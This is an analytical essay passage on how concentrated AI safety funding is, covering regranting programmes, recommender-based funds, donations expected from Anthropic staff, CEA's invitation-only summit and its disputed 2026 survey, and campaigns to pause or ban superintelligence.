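| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | | **3.0** | |

AI safety money therefore seems to be spreading out, even as Coefficient more than doubles its giving. The size of the change is uncertain. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and if only $700 million of it goes to AI, the effective number for 2026 is 3.9. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI grants in November, and without its $250 million the effective number is 2.4. Manifund's forecasts also change quickly. An earlier edition, *AI safety funder bulletin*, forecast $350 million from Longview and only $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

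A simple count of funders would have made control of grant money look much more spread out. Manifund's database of AI safety grants covered more than 700 funders when it opened in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, but nearly all of them are tiny beside Coefficient. The field has also grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, less than several of the smaller funders in the table planned to give in 2026.

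### Regranting

The Future Fund had used regranting in 2022, and MacAskill wanted a large donor to restart it. In regranting, individuals, often researchers or organisers with other jobs, each get a budget to give away. They look for projects, including ones too small or too new for a foundation to notice, and decide how much each should get. The organisation running the programme handles the payments and may give a bigger budget to people who choose well.

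The Future Fund's own small team could veto any grant in its regranting programme, whether the regrantor had a budget or could only recommend grants. One regrantor without a budget made 21 recommendations, and the team approved 11 of them, worth 32 per cent of the money requested. A person approached by another regrantor had the impression that the regrantor was mostly trying to guess what the team would accept. The programme gave the fund many more people looking for projects, but few of them could approve one. All the regrantors were spending Bankman-Fried's money, so they could not protect their grantees when it disappeared.

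New grantmakers started soon after the collapse. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five in 2023, four of them focused on AI or the long-term future. One of the five was Manifund's regranting programme, in which regrantors choose for themselves which projects to fund. Its proposals and grants are public.

Thirteen Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the programme had made $5.2 million of grants by the time Manifund published *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund wanted to raise $5 million for the next round, with $200,000 each for 15 people who had done well before and $50,000 each for 20 more. It argued mainly that grantmaking has diminishing returns, because a professional with millions to spend funds the best projects first and the last $100,000 goes to something much less promising. A part-time regrantor spends their first $100,000 on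 the best project they know about, which the professional may never have heard of.

Some early grants support this. In October 2023 a regrantor gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, so that he could spend five weeks on the subject instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk, a publication that then had a budget of $35,000 a year and no outside funding, received $38,000 and now has five full-time staff.

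Manifund's favourite example is weaker evidence for spreading out decisions than it looks. Four regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund treated the early grant like shares in a company and calculated that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme had given away in total. But that calculation measures success by what Coefficient later funded. It shows that regrantors can find Coefficient's future grantees early, which is useful. The case for spreading out decisions, however, depends at least as much on good projects that Coefficient would never have funded. Manifund also picked its examples from the grants that had turned out best.

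Regrantors also directed little money, about a third of one per cent of the AI safety money in the table for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a larger version, in which about 40 people can each approve grants from their own budget of $400,000 to $500,000, about $20 million altogether.

Coefficient Giving has mostly declined to spread out control of its grant money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) agreed that regranting can work well and noted that Coefficient does this on a large scale with GiveWell. But Alexander Berger doubted that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's would save much effort. This addressed efficiency rather than the reformers' concern about whose judgement counts. In September 2026, Coefficient did hand its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276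 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. BlueDot's staff can make different choices from Coefficient's, but they have reason to consider its views because BlueDot also had a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient.

### Several recommenders, one or two donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone furthest in separating the donor from the recommenders who judge grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its only donor until 2026. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars to an applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit of each further dollar falls as the grant grows. Software combines these estimates into a proposed division of the money. The donor can give some recommenders more weight than others and makes the final decision.

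This can produce quite different grants from a vote. Suppose three recommenders can each steer $1 million, and one is enthusiastic about a project that the other two consider worthless. A majority vote would reject it. Under the fund's method, the enthusiast can still send it money, so an unusual project needs only one strong supporter. Bostrom's model of the unilateralist's curse suggests that harmful projects are also more likely to get money this way, because only one recommender has to misjudge them. The donor makes the final decision, which gives some protection against this.

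In 2026 twelve recommenders worked in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. They recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, up from $34.33 million in 88 grants the year before. The organisers had evidently not fixed the division of the money in advance, since the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million to go through the Freedom track, which ended with $31.22 million, the most of the three.

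Delegation in the round also had limits. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers it, admitted that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and a backlash from some evaluators. The company did not forward some of the applications that evaluators had recommended. It consulted nine outside organisations on the more disputed grants, and later had to clarify that these organisations could not veto them. The donors also withdrew one recommendation after it was announced because they objected to the recipient's public statements.

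Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor that year and supplied $29.03 million of the round. Assuming that Moskovitz's fortune is also behind Coefficient's funding, adding this money to Coefficient's total lowers the effective number of funders for 2026 from 3.0 to 2.9. But people outside Coefficient advised on where the $29 million should go, which spread judgement more widely without adding a new source of money.

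Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, uses a similar process, with a round planned every month. The first round was expected to distribute about $45 million on the advice of 15 part-time evaluators. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Evaluators together receive 2 per cent of the money granted, and the platform takes another 3 per cent.

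EA Funds moved toward more central control. Its Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. In August 2026 EA Funds, by then part of CEA, closed the fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund under one full-time head. Several of the old fund's managers planned to carry on part-time elsewhere, including at Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons also received most of the money still set aside for the old fund's applicants.

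### Votes by members

Members have voted on how to give away real money, but only in small amounts. In 2023 CEA began holding year-end donation elections on the EA Forum. Readers give to a shared pot, and users vote on which charities should divide it, from a list that has included Rethink Priorities and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund. Only people who had a Forum account before the announcement can vote, which stops charities from recruiting new users to vote for them. These elections have drawn hundreds of voters and raised tens of thousands of dollars. Even a pot of $100,000 would be about one four-thousandth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

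In 2024 Manifund held a larger round, called EA Community Choice, with about $200,000. People involved in the movement could each direct between $100 and $800, depending on how involved they had been, to projects that had helped them. Their choices determined how Manifund divided another $100,000 in matching money, using quadratic funding. For each project, one takes the square root of every contribution, adds up the roots and squares the sum. If 25 people give $4 each, the result is (25 × 2)², or 2,500, while a single gift of $100 gives 10², or 100. Both projects have raised $100, but the one with 25 supporters gets a much larger share of the matching money.

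These votes offered a small-scale answer to the question of who belongs to EA, which had troubled Moskovitz in 2023. An old Forum account or a record of involvement was adequate proof when each voter controlled a few hundred dollars, but it might not be if the sums were large enough to attract people who wanted the money for something else. The votes are also a poor test of collective grantmaking, which the January 2023 proposals had called for across all of EA's money. Voters mostly chose among projects they already knew, without a specialist panel or long deliberation.

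Open applications are another way to widen access. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposed a public database where small AI safety projects could show donors what they needed. The project's first round received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 of them. Anyone could apply and be considered, even without connections, but *Find funding fast* reports that the first three reviewers all came from an existing circle, Manifund's regrantors.

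### New donors and old advisers

Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. This outside money had more than doubled from the year before. Coefficient's team for working with such donors grew from two people to ten. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost their fortune or changed their minds, Coefficient could now keep more of its work going. But its staff still investigate and recommend the grants, and donors who join its funds don't necessarily help choose them.

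Coefficient acknowledged the problem in October 2025, when it published an appeal for more AI safety funders to correct its blind spots. The Transformer article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the appeal as an honest admission. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, an AI news site.

Astralis is the clearest example of a new funder with independent money. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. It mainly funds work in Asia and Europe, where Coefficient's networks are presumably thinner. In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to a Berlin foundation that supports early-stage AI safety organisations and individuals at any stage of their careers. Astralis's website also lists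 Beckers as a supporter, so the two funders have some connection.

Longview Philanthropy is an example of a donor adviser that brings in money without opening up its decisions. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* invited ordinary donors to contribute to a public fund, but Longview was closing that fund by November 2026. Longview's private AI fund is for people giving more than $100,000, and only donors receive its reports. Confidentiality may be necessary for some grants, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Longview's choices differ much from Coefficient's.

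Several advisers have roles at more than one funder. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences and makes some grants through Manifund. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh advises it, and both evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. One person's opinion of an applicant, good or bad, may therefore count at two funds.

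People in the same circle do not always share the same views, though. Lightcone's evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. Tallinn lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Coefficient says it spreads its bets and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. On balance, the new funds have added some independent judgement, but less than one might expect from the number of funds.

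The funders on Manifund's list differ more in their opinions than in their sources of money. Four are backed by investors in the AI company Anthropic, whose first large investment round, in 2021, included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic. In October 2026 Coefficient announced a partial safeguard for new investments. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in policies that affect the company.

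### Money from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could lead to donations much larger than all these sums. The company reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also planned to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the money will go to work on poverty, animals or politics.

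How the new money affects the concentration of funding depends on who advises these donors. If $1 billion a year of it goes to AI safety, on top of the total expected for 2026, the effective number of funders could rise to 6.4 or fall to 2.0.

| How donors give the extra $1 billion | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Seven donors give equal amounts and decide separately | 6.4 |
| One new adviser directs all of it | 3.8 |
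| Coefficient directs all of it | 2.0 |

Busy people who have suddenly become rich have good reasons to choose one of the last two options, since choosing grants well takes time. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicted that Coefficient, Longview and other established funders would absorb much of the incoming money. Many of the donors also know these funders' staff. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four of its main competitors combined.

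Even if Anthropic's staff decided separately where to donate, they would share an interest in the company's success. Transformer wrote that groups campaigning to stop AI development would probably get little from them, while groups that test models or do research useful to the company would do well. Karnofsky himself noted that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to organisations that might review its safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the companies. Several other organisations had no published policy.

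Unlike Bankman-Fried's gifts, gifts of Anthropic shares are unlikely to be reclaimed, even if the price collapses, because Anthropic sells a real product and its employees earned the shares legitimately. The risk to grantees is that future gifts shrink, and that many donors cut back at the same time because they all own the same shares. Seven such donors therefore give an organisation less security than seven who made their money in different industries.

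The same question applies even more strongly to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's team for making society more resilient to AI, and AI safety groups have no way to apply for its grants. If the foundation spends what Manifund expects, it will be the field's second-largest funder in its first year, and it will count as a new and independent source in any calculation like the one above.

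### Whether concentration is inevitable

Events since 2022 mostly support MacAskill's argument that unequal wealth makes a dominant donor likely. Several groups tried to diversify funding after EA lost its second-largest donor, but three years later the largest donor still provided 72 per cent of the AI safety money in Manifund's list, and the biggest new fortunes come from one company.

Uneven wealth explains why most of the money comes from Moskovitz, but a very rich donor can still let other people decide how to spend it. Moskovitz told the reformers in 2023 that he didn't like having the responsibility, and in 2026 he tried sharing it by giving a total of about $34 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. That was roughly 3 per cent of what Coefficient planned to spend on catastrophic risks that year.

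The better explanation is that sharing decisions takes money and effort. Outside evaluators need training, fees and access to private information, and in the 2026 round donors, administrators and evaluators badly misunderstood one another. Coefficient's specialists may also choose better grants on average. Neither is a reason to stop at 3 per cent, since a donor could raise the share gradually and compare results.

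This delegation lasts only as long as the donor wants it to. Tallinn and Moskovitz can replace their recommenders or skip the next round, and grantees know this. To make it permanent, a donor would have to give the money irrevocably to separate foundations, which is close to the manifesto's proposal to break up Open Philanthropy.

MacAskill pointed out that other donors could steer some of Open Philanthropy's money by choosing where to give, because it limited how much of many organisations' budgets it would cover. If it will pay at most half of a charity's budget, each dollar from someone else allows it to add another. This gives small donors more influence than their share of the money suggests, but Open Philanthropy sets the limit and still decides whether to fund the charity.

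## The invitation-only summit of AI safety leaders

Many of the people who give and receive AI safety grants meet at the Summit on Existential Security, a residential event that CEA runs for people trying to prevent human extinction and comparable catastrophes. It is larger than CEA's closed meeting of organisation heads, and its guests talk mostly about AI rather than the effective altruism movement. In 2026 the organisers surveyed guests and published their answers as the views of AI safety leaders. Several readers objected that CEA had mostly surveyed people who already agreed with one another.

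### What CEA disclosed

CEA announced the first summit in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. In *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, Labenz and Thomson (2023) wrote that the events team wanted to be more open about its work, but they did not promise details of every event. They expected about 160 guests, roughly three times as many as at the previous year's Coordination Forum. Guests would discuss important subjects that no research group fully covered, and work on specific plans near the end of the summit.

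The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a committee of eight advisers pick guests for their work and for how much they could help other guests. CEA also asked roughly 25 people to recommend colleagues who might be less well known elsewhere in the field, because guests with fewer connections had often gained the most from earlier events. It said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. The recommendations were a sensible way to look beyond one circle, but they could reach only people whom CEA's contacts already knew. CEA did not name the advisers or the guests, but it said that Isaac Dunn and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then an EV trustee, were helping with strategy and content.

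CEA held a second summit in 2024. *CEA is hiring for a Chief of Staff (Events Team)*, a job advertisement from August 2025, reported that guests at the first two summits had founded organisations, got jobs as chief executives, hired staff and raised money. It also said the summit "leads the field for coordinating senior stakeholders in AI Safety". In April 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) had called the summit annual, but the advertisement mentions no results from 2025, so CEA may have skipped that year.

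Another advertisement, *AI Special Projects Lead / Head of AI Special Projects*, gave the head of CEA's AI events the final say on the criteria for choosing guests and on the main content. By 2026 the AI events team was Ollie Rodriguez's, and *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team* (2026) described its events as "high-trust, intimate convenings". Few people outside the field seem to have known about them. When the 2026 survey came out, one reader searched for the summit by name and found only the survey and some material about 2023. Another reader, whose wife had attended, had to explain what it was.

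### The 2023 survey of AI safety experts

CEA first surveyed AI safety experts for the 2023 Coordination Forum. It sent questions to 54 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 19 answered. Eight worked on governance, eight on technical research and three on both. Justen, Base and Li analysed the answers at CEA and warned readers to treat them as the opinions of experts "well-known to experienced CEA employees".

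Most respondents agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the EA brand. Most also wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities. They were unsure about separating the groups at the top 100, or about giving AI safety its own offices in cities with many effective altruists. They disagreed over whether people building the AI safety field should make some EA principles a core part of it. Respondents who worked on governance agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that AI safety needed many more people from outside EA, but there were so few respondents that the difference may be due to chance.

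The experts CEA's staff knew well were probably friendlier to EA than the rest of the field, so their wish to drop its brand is hard to dismiss as hostility. Most of them also thought that engaging with EA improved people's AI safety work, for example by teaching them to take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. This result is less convincing because, as Justen and colleagues admitted, CEA was less likely to know experts who thought the opposite.

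CEA also asked how people doing important AI safety work outside EA viewed the movement. The answers were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral, but they were mostly insiders' impressions of what outsiders thought.

Dropping the EA brand would also only partly separate AI safety from EA. CEA asked respondents what share of EA's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next year or two. It told them to assume that the share was then 30 per cent and that organisations without close ties to the EA brand could use these resources. The answers ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. Respondents could therefore favour a separate public identity without wanting the field to be independent of EA's funders.

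### The February 2026 survey

The organisers surveyed guests again in February 2026, shortly before that year's summit. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication, whom they called "leaders and key thinkers in the x-risk [existential risk] and AI safety communities". They did not disclose how many people they had invited, how many had answered or who the 59 were. An older survey of people in the field, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, did identify the groups it went to, such as MIRI's research team.

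The median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power over its future before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median respondent also gave an even chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers "on the current margin", meaning the next hour or dollar rather than the total. Respondents chose from five options, which the organisers scored from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". If a foundation spends $80 million a year on one danger and $20 million on another, an adviser could favour "less" for the first and "more" for the second while still thinking the first deserves $70 million.

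Respondents agreed most strongly on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on it, and the average was +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good as well as making sure humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14, so respondents leaned very slightly towards less effort on the danger that much of the field was created to address.

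That average combined two opposing groups. Respondents who thought such AI had even odds of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those with later dates leaned clearly towards less. The overall result therefore depended on how many of each group CEA had invited and persuaded to answer. As a hypothetical example, if 27 respondents with early dates averaged +0.4 and 32 with later dates averaged −0.6, the overall average would be −0.14. Replacing ten of the second group with people like those in the first would raise it to +0.03, removing the lean against work on misalignment without anyone changing their mind.

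The organisers also asked 58 people to pick up to three fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and America came near the top. Technical AI safety research, the field's original work, came tenth, with 15 per cent. For comparison, each field would have got only 21 per cent if everyone had used all three choices and the choices had been spread evenly. The question was also about extra resources, so someone who thought technical research was both vital and well funded had good reason to leave it out.

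Guests had also written memos for the summit, and from these the organisers reported a broad consensus that AI safety lacked talented people more than money. This may well be true, but the directors of funded organisations would naturally notice hiring difficulties first. A founder whom the main funders had turned down might disagree, and was probably less likely to be at the summit.

### The argument over who was asked

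The sharpest criticism came from a commenter whom others called Jan. He was almost certainly Jan Kulveit, who studies how large numbers of imperfectly rational agents interact and has written about people gradually losing influence to AI. He said the guests were "heavily selected for belief alignment" with the ideas around EA, Constellation (a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley) and Trajan House (CEA's office building in Oxford).

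Jan described the process as an echo chamber. He said CEA chose guests partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the most central people who held them, surveyed the guests, and then presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. He pointed out that human takeover ranked highest after several widely read memos by prominent people had argued for giving it more attention. In his memo for the other closed meeting the year before, MacAskill had also urged EA to take up the risk of coups that use AI.

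The organiser who ran the survey agreed that some talks and some of the most popular memos stressed human takeover, and that some guests had answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers recommended memos only at the start. Soon after the memo site opened, they began ranking memos by guests' votes. Memos about dangers from AI that obeys its owners did very well, while some of the organisers' early picks got fewer votes. The organiser also thought that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data.

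The votes are good evidence against the suggestion that the organisers pushed an idea on unwilling guests, but not against the complaint about selection, because CEA had chosen the voters. The organisers could have tested the effect of the memos by comparing answers given before and after the memo site opened, if they had recorded the dates.

Jan also thought the question about priorities was confusing. Some guests probably treated it as dividing a fixed budget, while others may have voted for more of everything. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support, so their answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A score of −0.14 could therefore mean that guests had come to think misaligned AI mattered less, or only that it already got more attention than the other dangers.

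He estimated that the guests represented "maybe ~30%" of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, but showed no calculation. The share would probably be much larger if measured by funding, since Coefficient Giving supplied most of the field's money, and it would be tiny if measured by the number of people who worry about AI.

But even a rough figure shows how little can be inferred about everyone else from the summit's average. If Jan's 30 per cent is right and the respondents spoke accurately for that part of the field, the 73 per cent of them who wanted more work on human takeover represent 22 per cent of the whole field. Total support could then be anywhere from 22 per cent, if everyone else disagreed, to 92 per cent, if everyone else agreed. Inviting more guests from the same circle would not narrow that range.

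The organiser replied that an event about existential risk would naturally attract people with such views. Richard Ngo answered that this missed the point, because several other groups also cared about existential risk. He listed five:

- the circle around MIRI;
- PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI;
- academic researchers in machine learning;
- people who study how many AI systems, governments and other groups affect one another;
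- people around Anthropic, who are more willing than the summit's core group to race other developers.

Ngo placed himself and Jan in the fourth group, whose approach he had promoted in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). He had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming independent. He also gave up his membership of Constellation, arguing that AI companies had captured much of AI safety. The two main critics therefore knew the summit's circle well, but they were also complaining that their own school of thought had been neglected. A guest at the summit replied that about two and a half of the five groups had been decently represented.

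That score depends on how one divides the field. For example, *aog's Shortform* puts MIRI and PauseAI in one group and Anthropic and Constellation in another. If this is right, Anthropic's staff were not really outsiders at the summit. Ngo later wrote that Anthropic was "now implicitly the cultural/financial/leadership center of EA", which makes it an odd addition to his list.

Ngo's second objection was in the opposite direction from Jan's. He thought that only a few people in each group were real intellectual leaders, so any gathering as big as the summit would mix them with many others. CEA had similarly described a mix of established and less connected people in 2023. Such a mix was good for introducing people to one another, but it made "leaders and key thinkers" a poor label for those who answered the questionnaire.

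Other readers were more concerned about people with no connection to the summit. One noted that people who expect advanced AI to be a very long way off seldom become AI safety leaders, and that those who work on AI's present harms usually call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observed that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks. Another reader compared the guests with the 2,778 published researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The middle half of the guests' forecasts ran from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half of the researchers' forecasts for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a stricter standard, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two sets of forecasts, but the guests were clearly a much more uniform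 group.

The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of consensus. CEA chose the participants from overlapping circles, yet their answers about humanity's prospects ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, so the wider field must be at least as divided. The averages also help predict what well-funded organisations will do next, because the guests included people who run them.

### Inviting the strongest critics

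Ngo proposed a different measure of diversity: whether the organisers had invited the few people in each group who most strongly criticised the prevailing view. He suggested Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, for PauseAI; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka for MIRI's circle; Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for the academics; and Ben Hoffman and Michael Vassar for Ngo's own group. He named nobody for Anthropic. He did not know the guest list, but guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

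This is a better test than counting guests from each group, because organisers can fill a quota with the members who agree with them most. Ngo's version still relies on one person's choice of groups and critics. Habryka, for instance, had already attended at least two of CEA's closed meetings, so inviting him would not have brought in someone new. Organisers may also have good reasons to turn down a particular critic, such as past conduct.

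CEA could avoid some of these problems by asking each group to nominate its own critic. It could then publish how many nominees it invited and how many came, without naming anyone. It could also send the questionnaire before any memos, disclose the response rate, and report each group's answers separately. If PauseAI's nominees and Anthropic's staff both wanted more work on human takeover, their agreement would be much more informative than 40 more votes from people who work in the same office.

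Others have tried more open methods. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put the same questions to a panel of 14 researchers, some of them named, and to anyone on the EA Forum who wanted to vote, to compare their answers. The Center for Existential Safety runs the *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call*, a monthly online meeting for leaders of organisations in the field. Leaders register with a work email address instead of waiting for an invitation, and 26 people attended one call.

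Open registration would be harder at a residential event where guests want to speak in confidence, and it would favour whoever had the most free time. But CEA could let rival groups choose some of the guests without giving up much control. At a summit the size of the one planned for 2023, each of Ngo's five groups could have chosen four guests, and CEA would still have chosen the other 140.

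## Who sets AI safety strategy, 2023 to 2026

CEA decides who attends its summit, but nobody needs its permission to organise a protest, write a bestseller or open a government laboratory to promote AI safety. People did all three between 2023 and 2026, and some of them had little previous involvement in effective altruism.

Pluralism is better measured by whether separately funded organisations pursue rival strategies than by the number of organisations, because one donor can fund fifty of them. Strategies are rivals if they cannot all be right. For example, banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is a rival to helping a careful company build it first. A pluralistic field would also have leaders who came from outside EA and don't owe it their jobs, and a group could publicly criticise the main funder or the big AI companies and still be operating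 two years later.

### The field in early 2023

At the end of 2022, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, three quarters of them on technical research. Even academic work in the field relied on EA money. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley when it opened in 2016, and $55 million to found a policy centre at Georgetown University in 2019.

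*Big Picture AI Safety* is the best record of what specialists thought at the time. It is a set of 17 interviews conducted from March 2023 to February 2024 and published by the research organisation FAR AI. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions but also chose people who were easy to reach. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

Eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular. Some wanted better relations with academics, social scientists or people who work on AI's present harms. Four thought that too many people adopted the views of a small elite, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the researcher Paul Christiano. More may have held these views, because the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone.

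The interviewees also disagreed about strategy. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. People worried about AI safety had helped start OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five interviewees thought the world would probably be better off without those companies. Daniel Filan said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Three interviewees complained that the field was too close to the AI companies, and three complained that it had neglected public opinion and government.

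In 2023, people in AI safety already disagreed about strategy, but few organisations acted on the less popular views. For example, hardly anyone was paid to campaign for a halt to AI development.

### Campaigns to pause or ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the first large public demand in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the institute, which he founded in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and others. FLI has always had supporters in EA, but it does not need EA's funders, because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

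FLI's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Most of the famous signatories had no position in EA that they could lose by signing.

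Established organisations with their own members followed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders alongside FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI. The co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, include the businessman Frank McCourt and FLI's Aguirre. A teachers' union is funded by its members' dues and has its own reasons to worry about AI, so it could continue if every EA donor withdrew. But FLI helped bring many of these groups together, and they may be less active on superintelligence without it.

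PauseAI depends more on the EA community. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023, and its volunteers hold protests outside AI companies. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch, previously worked at Rethink Priorities. PauseAI has relied on individual gifts and small grants. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 2026), Vael Gates described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates had founded such a group and so had an interest in saying this, but guests at CEA's summit that year had also ranked advocacy near the top of the fields that needed more resources.

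ControlAI tries to persuade politicians directly. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported in December 2025. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, directs ControlAI's American work. Leahy has some connection to EA, since Conjecture received money through EV in 2022, but no EA institution appoints ControlAI's leaders or approves its plans.

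ControlAI says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed its statement on superintelligence. In America, it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months with roughly one member of staff. Signing a statement takes a politician little effort, and the campaign has not produced a ban. Still, a small organisation got politicians to consider a policy that few people in AI safety would publicly defend in 2022.

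*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the EA Forum, compared the group's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. The evaluators judged that giving ControlAI more money was likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. EA's evaluators were assessing a strategy that others had already chosen and tried.

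The same happened at 80,000 Hours, which had long advised people to seek influential jobs. In November 2026, its podcast host Wiblin (2026) argued in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the general public could have a larger effect than the AI companies, because politicians fear voters will blame them for a disaster. PauseAI had based its work on much the same idea for three years.

In January 2024 MIRI shifted its focus to public argument and policy. It had spent most of its history on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoning machine would behave, but decided that this research would not succeed before companies built superintelligence. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is older than EA, and large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 had made it less dependent on Open Philanthropy's grants.

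MIRI's leaders openly oppose the strategy of Anthropic, in which Tallinn and Moskovitz invested, and MIRI has survived. Oliver Habryka's organisation, which runs LessWrong, has also survived. Open Philanthropy stopped funding it in 2024, and Habryka raised money from Tallinn's fund and from readers instead. In 2026 Moskovitz offered money to Habryka's new grant platform. But both organisations were already famous and had rich admirers. A new group that offended the same funders would have fewer other sources of money, and in 2026 the donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund did withdraw a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements.

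### Governments, universities and start-ups

Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. Its first chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities and pays for outside research. America, Canada, Australia and others set up their own bodies.

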